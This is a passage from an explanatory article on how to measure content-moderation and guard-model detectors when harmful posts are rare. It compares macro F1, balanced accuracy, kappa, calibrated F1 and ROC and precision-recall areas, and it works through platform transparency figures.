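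Many of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These made up an average of 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model for each sample scored as most hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, US and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the list. Offensive and hateful tweets share swear words, and offensive tweets are between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

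Precision depends heavily on the ratio of offensive to hateful tweets. If a detector catches 90% of hateful tweets, wrongly flags 20% of offensive ones and never flags a neutral one, then with 2.5 offensive tweets per hateful one, it raises 0.5 false alarms for every 0.9 hateful tweets it catches, a precision of 64%. With 19 offensive tweets per hateful one, it raises 3.8 false alarms for every 0.9 catches, and precision is 19%. The detector's false-alarm rate over all safe tweets also depends on what share of them are offensive, so it can change when the detector moves to a new platform or language. The calculation with 90% recall and 5% false alarms doesn't account for this.

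Other frequent false alarms were neutral tweets that quoted someone else's hate speech, and replies whose meaning depended on a conversation that was not included in the model's input.

Both studies tested models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers did not have platforms' private detectors or user data. Better detectors will have a higher R/f, but they will still have to deal with several hundred safe posts for each hateful one.

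### How much people would have to read

If human reviewers check a detector's flags, the important measure is how many posts they must read to find a given share of the hateful ones. For Nigeria, Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing the 1% of tweets ranked most likely to be hateful would catch 60% of the hateful tweets. That is about 9,200 tweets a day, which a small team could manage. Reviewing 10% would catch 76%.

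| Reviewed | Hateful tweets found | Tweets read per hateful one | Two-class macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always-safe) | 0% | none | 0.500 |
| Top 1% | 60% | 10 | 0.580 |
| Top 10% | 76% | 82 | 0.486 |

The last two columns are calculated from the other figures, with every reviewed tweet counted as flagged. A team that reviewed 10% of tweets and found three quarters of the hate would have a lower macro F1 than a team that did nothing. The score understates how useful the detector is for sorting tweets, although the extra reading does find little hate. Going from 1% to 10% means reading about 83,000 more tweets a day to find roughly 240 more hateful ones, or nearly 350 tweets for each.

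The first 1% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and a precision of about 10%. On a set with equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 98.5%, so the difference is due to rarity alone.

The result varies a lot by place. In most of the HateDay samples, reviewing 1% of tweets would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones. Reviewing 10% would find 70% to 90%, but only 40% in Turkish. That 10% was 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English.

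### Training on a realistic mixture

Developers also choose the mix of safe and unsafe prompts used to train a detector. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted the guard model Llama Guard 3 to prompts in the Chinese used in Taiwan. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe, and another on a balanced set of 2,336. Both training sets contained about 1,170 unsafe prompts, so in practice the first differed by having about 14,000 more safe ones. The test set had 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe.

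| Training mixture | Precision | Recall | Harmful-class F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.002 |
| 50% unsafe | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.009 |

The two versions have almost the same F1 score on the test set, and Chu and colleagues regard the false-alarm rate as the difference that matters in practice. Their point is stronger when harmful content is rare. If the recalls and false-alarm rates stayed the same at a prevalence of 1%, the first version would have a precision of 83% and an F1 of 0.88, and the second a precision of 51% and an F1 of 0.67. The F1 gap would grow from 0.003 on the test set to more than 0.2.

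The two false-alarm rates are based on little evidence, however. They come from one and five false alarms among 532 safe prompts, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The safe prompts were also easy to classify, because Chu and colleagues drew them from prompts that automatic tools had already scored as low in toxicity.

Their 7.18% is "natural" only in a loose sense. They aimed to match the unsafe rate in ToxicChat, a data set of real chatbot conversations, and did so partly by adding 633 unsafe prompts that a language model had written by altering safe ones. In their raw data, they confirmed only 48 of 21,012 different prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot as unsafe, or 0.23%, though the automatic tools that selected prompts for human review may have missed others.

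### Counting what a detector missed

Precision is fairly easy to measure on a live platform because people can label a sample of the flagged posts. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on how many harmful posts the detector missed, and these are scattered among millions of harmless ones.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, without defining accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that the phrase should mean precision and recall. Low precision means a platform interferes with lawful speech, and low recall means it fails the people illegal content targets. Plain accuracy measures neither. They ran a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. It was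 nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments. A classifier that labels every comment safe would have been 94% accurate.

To estimate a share p of harmful posts within a relative error r, 95% of the time, a simple random sample needs

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

labelled posts. For an error of 20%, this is about 96 / p when p is small, so annotators must keep reading until they have found roughly 96 harmful posts. Wei and colleagues give the numbers for several shares.

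| Share to be estimated | Labels for ±20% | Labels for ±10% | Labels for ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

This share is the false omission rate from the section on costs, the proportion of *unflagged* posts that are harmful. Wei and colleagues call it the false negative rate. It is smaller than the prevalence and shrinks as the detector improves. For the detector with 90% recall and 5% false alarms, it is about 0.1% when 1% of posts are harmful. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 90,000 labels at that prevalence and about 570,000 at a prevalence of 0.16%.

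The resulting uncertainty about recall can be small if recall is high. If the number of misses is uncertain by 20%, the recall of that detector lies between 88% and 92%, while the keyword filter's recall lies between 29% and 38%.

These sample sizes explain why the Nigerian and global Twitter studies could measure recall only roughly, even with tens of thousands of labels per sample. The 60% recall for Nigeria is a share of 49 tweets, so the true value could plausibly lie between 46% and 74%. The Kenyan sample had only 31 hateful tweets.

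Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which needs fewer labels. A classifier scores all the unflagged posts, and the researchers group them by score. People then label a random sample from each group, and the researchers combine the results, weighted by group size. Groups in which almost every post is safe need few labels, which leaves more for the uncertain groups. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people make every final judgment. In simulations on the news comments, the best versions reduced the number of labels needed by up to half.

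They then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities, where it saved 15% to 42%. Moderators had removed at most 10% of the personal attacks in the politics community and at most 84% in the legal advice community. These are upper limits because the researchers did not have the text of the removed comments and counted every removal as correct.

### What the large platforms publish

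Tonneau and colleagues report that published estimates of the prevalence of hate speech on large platforms range from 0.003% to 0.7%. Platforms usually report a share of views instead of a share of posts, so a widely seen post counts more. YouTube estimates this share by sampling video views and having reviewers check whether the videos broke its rules, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

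The newest figures from a large platform are in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year.

| Content, second quarter of 2026 | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content | 0.20–0.21% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.07–0.08% | not given in the summary |

Violent content had risen on both platforms since the end of 2025, and Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. Nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% after Meta began using large language models to find what its earlier systems missed.

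On a test set with 0.2% harmful posts, the detector with 90% recall and 5% false alarms would have a precision of 3.5% and a macro F1 of 0.52. Meta's figures describe what users still see after moderation, so its detectors face a different mixture. A low figure can mean that there was little harmful content or that Meta removed most of it. One would also need to know how much Meta removed to tell which is true and to work out recall.

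In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in one quarter of 2025. By mid-2026 it put the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, so roughly one removal in eleven was a mistake. The first figure looks almost perfect because it is a share of all items posted, nearly all of which were harmless and never at risk of removal.

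Prevalence figures also depend on who labels the samples. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which Meta attributes to new training for its reviewers. Meta also said it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence in later reports. Wei and colleagues warn that an estimate based only on a classifier's labels inherits the classifier's errors, so figures from before and after the introduction of AI tools may not be comparable.

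A platform-wide average can also hide what happens to particular people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after Meta relaxed its moderation rules in 2025. The group found a steep rise in violent threats, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

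## Which other measures expose a trivial classifier, and what do they hide?

Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and Cohen's kappa expose a trivial classifier because every classifier that ignores the content gets the same average score (0.5 for balanced accuracy, 0 for the other two). But they hide other problems. Balanced accuracy, for example, changes very little when a detector raises twenty false alarms for each harmful post it catches.

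The table compares five classifiers on the 10,000 posts, 100 of which are harmful. Both detectors catch 90 of the harmful posts, and the column headings identify them by their false-alarm rates. For measures that need a score for every post, a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0.

| Measure | Always-safe | Always-harmful | Random flagging at 1% | 20% detector | 1% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
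| Two-class macro F1 | 0.497 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.809 |
| Harmful-class F1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.623 |
| Precision | none | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.476 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of the two recalls) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.850 | 0.945 |
| Geometric mean of the two recalls | 0 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.849 | 0.944 |
| Youden's J (recall minus false-alarm rate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.890 |
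| Matthews correlation | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0.172 | 0.650 |
| Cohen's kappa (accuracy corrected for chance) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.618 |
| F1 calibrated to 50% harmful | 0 | 0.667 | 0.020 | 0.857 | 0.942 |
| F1 calibrated to 0.1% harmful | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.151 |
| F1 gain | minus infinity | 0.500 | 0 | 0.888 | 0.994 |
| F1 rescaled against always-harmful | −0.020 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.064 | 0.615 |
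| ROC area | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.850 | 0.945 |
| Average precision | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.430 |
| Recall with at most 5% false alarms | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Recall with at least 50% precision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-label recall (lower of the two recalls) | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

A trivial classifier beats the 20% detector in only two rows, macro F1 and recall under a 5% false-alarm limit. The 20% detector cannot meet that limit.

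### Measures that correct for chance

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recall on harmful posts and the recall on safe posts. The recall on safe posts is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the 20% detector gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is the recall on harmful posts minus the false-alarm rate, the same R − f that measured skill in the rearranged macro F1 formula. It is 0.70 for the same detector and averages zero for any classifier whose output doesn't depend on the posts. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, so the two measures rank classifiers in the same order.

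Opitz explains the measure through betting. A player stakes one coin on the label of each post at fair odds. One post in 100 is harmful, so a correct "harmful" pays 100 coins and a correct "safe" pays 1.01. Betting on the 20% detector's labels returns 9,000 coins on the harmful posts and 8,000 on the safe ones. Subtracting the 10,000 coins staked leaves a profit of 7,000, which is J times the number of posts. Betting on always-safe's labels returns 9,900 × 1.01 ≈ 10,000 coins, so the player breaks even.

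Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the true label and the flag, both treated as yes-or-no variables:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Cohen's kappa is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the average accuracy of flagging the same number of posts at random. The 20% detector has an accuracy of 0.801. Flagging 2,070 posts at random would average 0.787, so its kappa is 0.014 / 0.213 = 0.065.

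Both measures turn out to be J times a factor. If the four counts are shares of all posts, TP × TN − FP × FN simplifies to π(1 − π)(R − f), or π(1 − π)J. With q for the share of posts flagged, the formulas become

Matthews correlation = J × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

kappa = J × 2π(1 − π) / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)].

The factors in kappa and Matthews correlation each equal 1 when the detector flags as many posts as there are harmful ones. The 20% detector flags twenty times as many, and its factors are 0.25 and 0.09. Macro F1 also penalises overflagging, but it subtracts the penalty from the skill term, so a detector with some skill can score below a classifier with none. Kappa and Matthews correlation multiply the skill by the penalty, so a detector with any skill scores above zero.

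Matthews correlation is undefined for both constant classifiers because the formula gives 0/0. TP + FP is zero if a classifier flags nothing, and TN + FN is zero if it flags everything. Zero is a natural substitute, since random flagging averages zero at every rate in between. On a test set without safe items, such as the HarmBench prompts, Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy are undefined for every guard.

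The program that flags only one post, correctly, scores 0.670 on the F1 of averages. It does badly on the other measures, with a balanced accuracy of 0.505, a Matthews correlation of 0.10 and a kappa of 0.02.

Kappa and Matthews correlation have the opposite weakness from balanced accuracy, because a low value can come from the mix of posts as easily as from the detector. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as toxicity labellers, the model Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments. It caught 65.1% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others, which gives a J of 0.46 but a kappa of only 0.25. The published rates imply that 7% to 8% of the comments were toxic, and Haiku flagged 22.3%. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the same error rates would give a kappa of 0.46.

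Some researchers recommend Matthews correlation as the standard for all binary classification, because it is high only when precision and recall are high for both classes. It is often described as a "balanced measure" that suits classes of very different sizes. Lovell and colleagues trace that description to Wikipedia editors and cite a 2020 paper by Zhu that disputes it. They also note that the leading advocates of Matthews correlation make exceptions for test sets with an unrepresentative prevalence and for comparisons between data sets. The first exception covers hate-speech benchmarks with added hateful posts, and the second covers averages over several guard benchmarks.

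### Balanced accuracy for choosing an LLM judge

The fullest recent argument for balanced accuracy concerns LLM judges, language models that label other models' answers so that developers can compare how often each model breaks a rule. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from what a judge's mistakes do to such a comparison. If a share x of a model's answers really break the rule, the judge flags a share

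y = Rx + f(1 − x) = f + Jx.

When two models differ by some amount in x, the judge therefore measures J times that amount, so a J of 0.5 halves the difference and a J of 0.9 nearly preserves it. J does not depend on the prevalence in the labelled set used to test the judge, so developers can compare judges even when that set is unbalanced, as such sets usually are.

The main example in Collot and colleagues' paper has 1,000 labelled items, 83 of them violations. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B finds 47 and raises 69. Accuracy, F1 and macro F1 (0.71 against 0.68) are higher for B, but balanced accuracy is higher for A (0.81 against 0.75), and Collot and colleagues call A the right choice. In a moderation queue, A would catch 16 more violations than B but raise 64 more false alarms, so A would be the better tool only if missing a violation is worse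 than raising four false alarms.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which ranked five models by violation rate. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. However, they drew each judge's recall and false-alarm rate independently between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than chance. Part of balanced accuracy's advantage may come from avoiding judges that nobody would consider.

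Balanced accuracy ignores precision, which falls sharply when harmful content is rare. Balanced accuracy is one minus the mean of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and the risk formula weights those two rates equally only when λ is (1 − π)/π. Ranking detectors by balanced accuracy therefore counts one miss as heavily as one false alarm on a balanced set, 99 false alarms when 1% of posts are harmful, and 624 when 0.16% are. A platform might agree with such a weight, but the share of harmful posts determines it, and nobody chose it deliberately.

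In the running example, a cautious detector that catches half of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones raises 10 false alarms for 50 catches. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75. The 20% detector raises 1,980 false alarms for 90 catches, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at 0.85.

For rare behaviour, the objection applies even to comparing models, which is the use Collot and colleagues had in mind. Suppose two chatbots break a rule in 0.5% and 1% of their answers, and a judge labels 10,000 answers from each. A judge with the error rates of the 20% detector would flag 20.35% and 20.7%. This 0.35-point gap is smaller than its typical chance variation of about 0.57 points, so the judge would rank the chatbots correctly only about 73% of the time. A judge with the cautious detector's error rates would flag 0.35% and 0.60%, with a chance variation of about 0.10 points, and would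 rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. Although the first judge has the higher J, it is a much worse choice here. The simulation would seldom have shown this, because it drew its models' rates of rule-breaking uniformly from 1% to 50%.

Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision, and they recommend also checking the full confusion matrix. Their argument also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model, an assumption that fails if the judge favours answers from models related to it.

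### F1 at a reference prevalence

Another way to make scores comparable is to keep F1 but compute it as if every test set had the same share of harmful items. In the formula for harmful-class F1 given earlier, prevalence enters only through the factor on the false-alarm rate, (1 − π)/π. Replacing π there with a fixed reference value π₀ gives the calibrated F1, which Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed for monitoring systems such as fraud detectors, where the share of fraud can change tenfold from one day to the next. In terms of counts, the only change is that each false alarm gets a weight:

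calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)].

Siblini and colleagues tested the idea on a million simulated items, lowering the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%. Ordinary F1 dropped steeply even though the classifier stayed the same, while calibrated F1 hardly changed. On credit-card data with 0.17% fraud, their related formula for the area under the precision-recall curve matched the average over repeated random subsamples that had the reference share of positives.

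*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses calibrated F1 for a different task, matching the features of sparse autoencoders to topics. Sparse autoencoders split a language model's internal activity into many separate features. Jørgensen and Hansen match each feature to a topic by checking how well its activity predicts the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Some tags are far more common than others, so ordinary F1 scores would not be comparable across tags. They set π₀ to 0.1% because it worked best in tuning. They suggest this is because users often leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing. A low π₀ penalizes false alarms heavily and so favours features that respond to posts mainly about the topic.

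In the running example, the score depends heavily on the reference π₀. At π₀ = 50%, each false alarm is weighted by about 0.01, and the 20% detector scores 0.857. At π₀ = 0.1%, each is weighted by about 10, and the same detector scores 0.009. Always-harmful scores 0.667 at π₀ = 50%, as it does on any balanced benchmark, so calibrating to 50% exposes always-safe but not always-harmful.

Calibration also hides how little evidence a score rests on. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 safe items, and a detector has 90% recall and five false alarms. Its ordinary F1 is 0.942, and one more false alarm would lower it by 0.001. Calibrated to 1% harmful, its F1 is 0.623, and one more false alarm would lower it by 0.04, because each now counts as 99. In simulations with 10,000 items, Jørgensen and Hansen found that calibrated F1 also varied widely when fewer than about 40 were positive, so they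 dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts. They suspect this stricter minimum is why a later run with ordinary F1 also worked well, which makes it unclear how much calibration itself helped.

Siblini and colleagues advise choosing π₀ close to the real prevalence. When positives are very rare, setting π₀ to 50% makes F1 more like the ROC area, which they wanted to avoid.

### F1 measured from a baseline

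Flach and Kull proposed in 2015 to rescale precision and recall so that the prevalence becomes the zero point. Siblini and colleagues give the formulas as

precision gain = (P − π) / [(1 − π)P] and recall gain = (R − π) / [(1 − π)R].

The mean of the two is the F1 gain, which equals (F1 − π) / [(1 − π)F1]. Always-harmful has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1, so its F1 gain is 0.5 on every test set. That fixed baseline is the attraction. The weakness is that scores crowd towards 1 when harmful posts are rare. A little algebra turns the two gains into

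precision gain = 1 − f/R and recall gain = 1 − [π/(1 − π)] × (miss rate / R).

At a prevalence of 1%, the factor π/(1 − π) is 1/99, so even a detector that misses nine harmful posts in ten has a recall gain of 0.91. Precision gain does not depend on prevalence, so the 20% detector gets 0.78 on it with a precision of 4.3%. The F1 gains of the two detectors are 0.888 and 0.994, a small difference given that the first raises 22 false alarms per harmful post caught and the second about one. For this reason, Siblini and colleagues consider the area under the gain curve hardly usable for very rare classes.

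A plainer rescaling puts always-harmful at 0 and a perfect detector at 1:

rescaled F1 = (F1 − b) / (1 − b), where b = 2π / (1 + π).

This rescaling has the same form as kappa, with the best content-blind score, b, in place of chance accuracy. It makes the guard benchmarks easier to read. An F1 of 70 becomes 0.58 on WildGuardTest and −0.11 on BeaverTails. The rescaling never changes the order of two systems on a single test set, since every score goes through the same formula, but it can change the order of their averages over several sets. Test sets without safe items must be left out, because b is 1 there and the formula divides by zero.

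For two-class macro F1, the best content-blind score is 0.5, so the rescaled score is twice the macro F1 minus one. The 20% detector gets −0.03 and always-safe gets −0.005. Rescaling makes it clear that the detector scores below the best content-blind score, but always-safe still ranks ahead of it.

### Areas under curves

Measures based on the area under a curve don't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. If a program outputs only flags, this area equals its balanced accuracy. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and average precision is the usual estimate of the area under it.

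The ROC area does not change with prevalence, because neither axis of the ROC curve depends on it. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* compares 18 measures across 156 versions of a data set that differ in prevalence. The ROC area varied least, both in each model's score and in the ranking of the models.

The stability of the ROC area can mislead. Siblini and colleagues argue that it gives false alarms too little weight, because it divides them by the number of safe items, which is huge when positives are rare. Sumpter adds that safe items that are easy to recognise push the area towards 1. In one simulation with 1,000 positives and 1,000 hard negatives, increasing the number of easy negatives from 100 to 1,000 and then 10,000 raised the area from 0.68 to 0.85 and then 0.96, although the classifier was no better at the hard ones. Two classifiers for mammogram regions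 both had an area of 0.92, but their best possible F1 scores were 0.60 and 0.69. A random sample of tweets consists mostly of easy negatives, so a hate-speech detector could have an ROC area close to 1 on it and still rank many merely offensive tweets above the hateful ones.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common claim that the precision-recall area is the better choice for rare classes. After searching more than 1.5 million papers, they report that researchers often make this claim without a citation or attribute it to papers that do not argue for it.

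Their first theorem expresses both areas in terms of the false-alarm rates found by setting the threshold at each harmful post's score in turn. The ROC area is one minus the average of those rates. For the precision-recall area, each rate is first divided by the share of all posts above the threshold, and the average is multiplied by 1 − π before it is subtracted from one. Few posts lie above the threshold near the top of the ranking, so the division gives false alarms there much more weight.

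McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping a harmful post with the safe one directly above it raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more when the pair is higher. Suppose two of ten posts are harmful, and they rank second and tenth. The ROC area is 0.44 and average precision is 0.35. Moving either harmful post up one place raises the ROC area to 0.50. Average precision rises to 0.60 if the second post moves up, but only to 0.36 if the tenth does.

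So the choice of measure depends on which mistakes matter, not just on how rare harmful posts are. A measure that concentrates on the top of the ranking makes sense when false alarms are worse than misses, as they are for a moderation team that can read only the highest-scoring 1% of posts. A platform that wants to miss as few threats as possible cares more about harmful posts with low scores, which average precision weights least.

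McDermott and colleagues also found a fairness problem with the precision-recall area. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly made whichever correction raised the overall precision-recall area most. The model improved far more for the group with 5%. When they instead reshuffled scores at random and kept the best of 15 attempts, the ROC area for the group with 1% fell. Both groups improved together when they optimised the overall ROC area. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar rates of positives and clearer where the rates differed a lot. They did not study hate speech, but by the same mechanism, developers who select models by average precision could favour those that recognise hatred of frequently attacked groups over those that also recognise rarer targets.

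### Recall at a fixed limit

A team with limited reviewers may care about only one point on the curve. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), by Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, presents a guard model for reviewing logged conversations and compares it with seven open models. For each model, it reports the share of harmful items caught at the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of safe items. A program that flags at random within that limit catches at most 5% of harmful items on average, so the trivial score is known in advance.

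The limit separates models that F1 puts level. On 3,195 user requests, 1,479 of them harmful, two models had almost the same F1.

| | Iris Content Guard | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with the default decision | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Safe requests flagged by default | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests caught, at most 5% false alarms | 78.6% | 46.6% |
| Harmful requests caught, at most 10% false alarms | 88.6% | 87.3% |

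DeepSeek's own verdicts catch about 87% of the harmful requests, so its collapse at the 5% false-positive limit comes from its scores. Ovalle and colleagues derive each score from the probability the model gives to the word for a violation, and for reasoning models these probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Raising the threshold therefore removes real violations along with false alarms. Keeping a random 58% of DeepSeek's flags would have met the limit and caught about 51% of the harmful requests, more than thresholding the scores did. Ties may explain part of this, because Ovalle and colleagues keep items with equal scores together.

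The ranking of the models depends on the false-alarm limit. At 5%, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B caught 66.1% of the harmful requests and beat DeepSeek, but at 10% it caught 74.9% and trailed DeepSeek by 12 points. Ovalle and colleagues therefore also report the area under the ROC curve between 0% and 10% false alarms, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their guard scores 0.73 and DeepSeek 0.48. They chose each threshold on the test items, but when they repeated the analysis with separate items, no model's recall at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 points.

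A 5% limit on the false positive rate is strict on this test set, where nearly half of the requests are harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same 78.6% recall would come with about six false alarms for every harmful request caught.

Fixing precision instead of the false-alarm rate deals with that problem only if the test mixture is realistic. *SIRF* (2026), on a model for screening risky content in industry, defines recall at precision P as the share of a class that the model finds at the lowest threshold where at least a share P of its flags are right. The threshold is set separately for each class and model. In one of the paper's test sets, 596 of the 1,000 items belong to the main group of violations, so a detector needs a recall about 6 times its false-alarm rate to reach 90% precision. If only 1% of items were violations, its recall would have to be 891 times its false-alarm rate. The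 measure is also harsh on rare content. The last detector in the table has a precision of 47.6%, so its recall at 50% precision is zero, the same as for always-safe.

### The worst label

Worst-label recall is the lowest recall on any label. A classifier that always gives the same label scores 0, and guessing averages at most 1/n with n labels. *Case as Judge* uses this measure to evaluate a moderation system that compares a post with a library of 40,000 labelled cases and assigns one of four risk levels by a vote among the most similar ones. The developers changed the library so that some levels had many more cases than others.

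| Largest label compared with smallest | Macro F1 | Worst-label recall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 83.8 | 76.6 |
| 2 times | 81.8 | 71.9 |
| 4 times | 76.5 | 63.7 |
| 8 times | 69.3 | 51.4 |

Macro F1 fell by 14.5 points while worst-label recall fell by 25.2, because macro F1 averages over four labels and dilutes the damage to any one of them. A macro F1 of 69.3 does not show that the system misses almost half of the posts at one level. But worst-label recall ignores precision, and the 20% detector gets a respectable 0.80. It also depends on only a few items when a label is rare in the test set. In the gaming chat contest, which had three extremism messages among 5,375, missing one of them would cap worst-label recall at 67%.

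### Which properties each measure has

Opitz compares measures by five properties. A measure is monotonic if a correct prediction never lowers it and an error never raises it. It is class-sensitive if the effect of a prediction can depend on the class. It is decomposable if it is a mean of one score per class. It is prevalence-invariant if it stays the same when one class becomes more common but the error rates do not change. The last property is a known ceiling on the scores of random classifiers, which the table gives for two classes.

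| Measure | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Score of random classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no fixed ceiling |
| Balanced accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes | exactly 0.5 |
| Geometric mean of recalls | yes | yes | yes | yes | at most 0.5 |
| Two-class macro F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | at most 0.5 |
| F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | exactly 0.5 |
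| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no fixed ceiling |
| Kappa | no | yes | no | no | exactly 0 |
| Matthews correlation | no | yes | no | no | exactly 0 |

Kappa can rise when a classifier makes another error, but with two classes this happens only if the classifier is worse than chance. For example, a classifier with one hit, ten misses, ten false alarms and no correctly passed posts has a kappa of −0.91, and 90 more false alarms would raise it to −0.20.

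Balanced accuracy has all five properties, and macro F1 lacks only prevalence invariance. Rescaling the counts so that all classes are equally common gives any measure this property, but it also makes some measures identical. Rescaled accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and with two classes, rescaled kappa equals J. Opitz does not see macro F1's lack of prevalence invariance only as a defect, because favouring flagging at the prevalence means that macro F1 also reflects how well the predictions fit the data set at hand. Opitz suggests that this mixture may explain its popularity.

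None of the five properties concerns precision or how serious different errors are, so balanced accuracy can have all five and still rank the 20% detector above the cautious one. Opitz suggests reporting several scores together, including accuracy and balanced accuracy, with the recall for each class when there are few classes. Recall carries over to other class mixtures, so readers can estimate precision on their own platform from recall, the expected prevalence and the share of posts that the classifier flags there. They cannot estimate recall from published precision in the same way.

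### The case for keeping macro F1

The strongest reason to keep macro F1 is that it responds to overflagging, which balanced accuracy and worst-label recall mostly miss. Most past contests also published it, so dropping it would make new results hard to compare with old ones. But macro F1 alone can't distinguish a detector with almost no skill from a skilled one that flags too much, since either could score 0.486. Comparing that score with the 0.497 of always-safe and the 0.500 of random flagging shows that it is bad. If the detector also has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, those rates show that it is skilled but flags too much, and a higher threshold might improve its score.

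*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* shows that the number of items, the prevalence and the two recalls determine all four counts, and therefore every measure in the first table that is based on a single set of flags. If a paper publishes those numbers, readers can compute kappa, calibrated F1 or the cost at their own λ. Macro F1 is then only a familiar summary that adds no information. Readers can't work out the two recalls from macro F1 and prevalence, because many different pairs of recalls give the same macro F1 at the same prevalence.

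Collot and colleagues give the main argument against relying on a pair of rates. One system may have better recall and another fewer false alarms, and someone choosing between them needs a single number. Macro F1 provides one, but the weight it gives misses relative to false alarms varies with the detector. In balanced accuracy, the class sizes set that weight, and in the risk formula, someone has to state it.

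The choice of measure matters more when positives are rare. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of 614 data sets with ten measures, including the best F1 on the positive class and the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves. Most of the data sets were fairly balanced, and even the two measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four data sets with fewer than 1% positives, many of the measures often disagreed about which model was best. Macro F1 was not among the ten, but it gives rare positives much the same weight as F1 does. It is probably most important to check its rankings against other measures when harmful content is rare, which is the case researchers chose it for.
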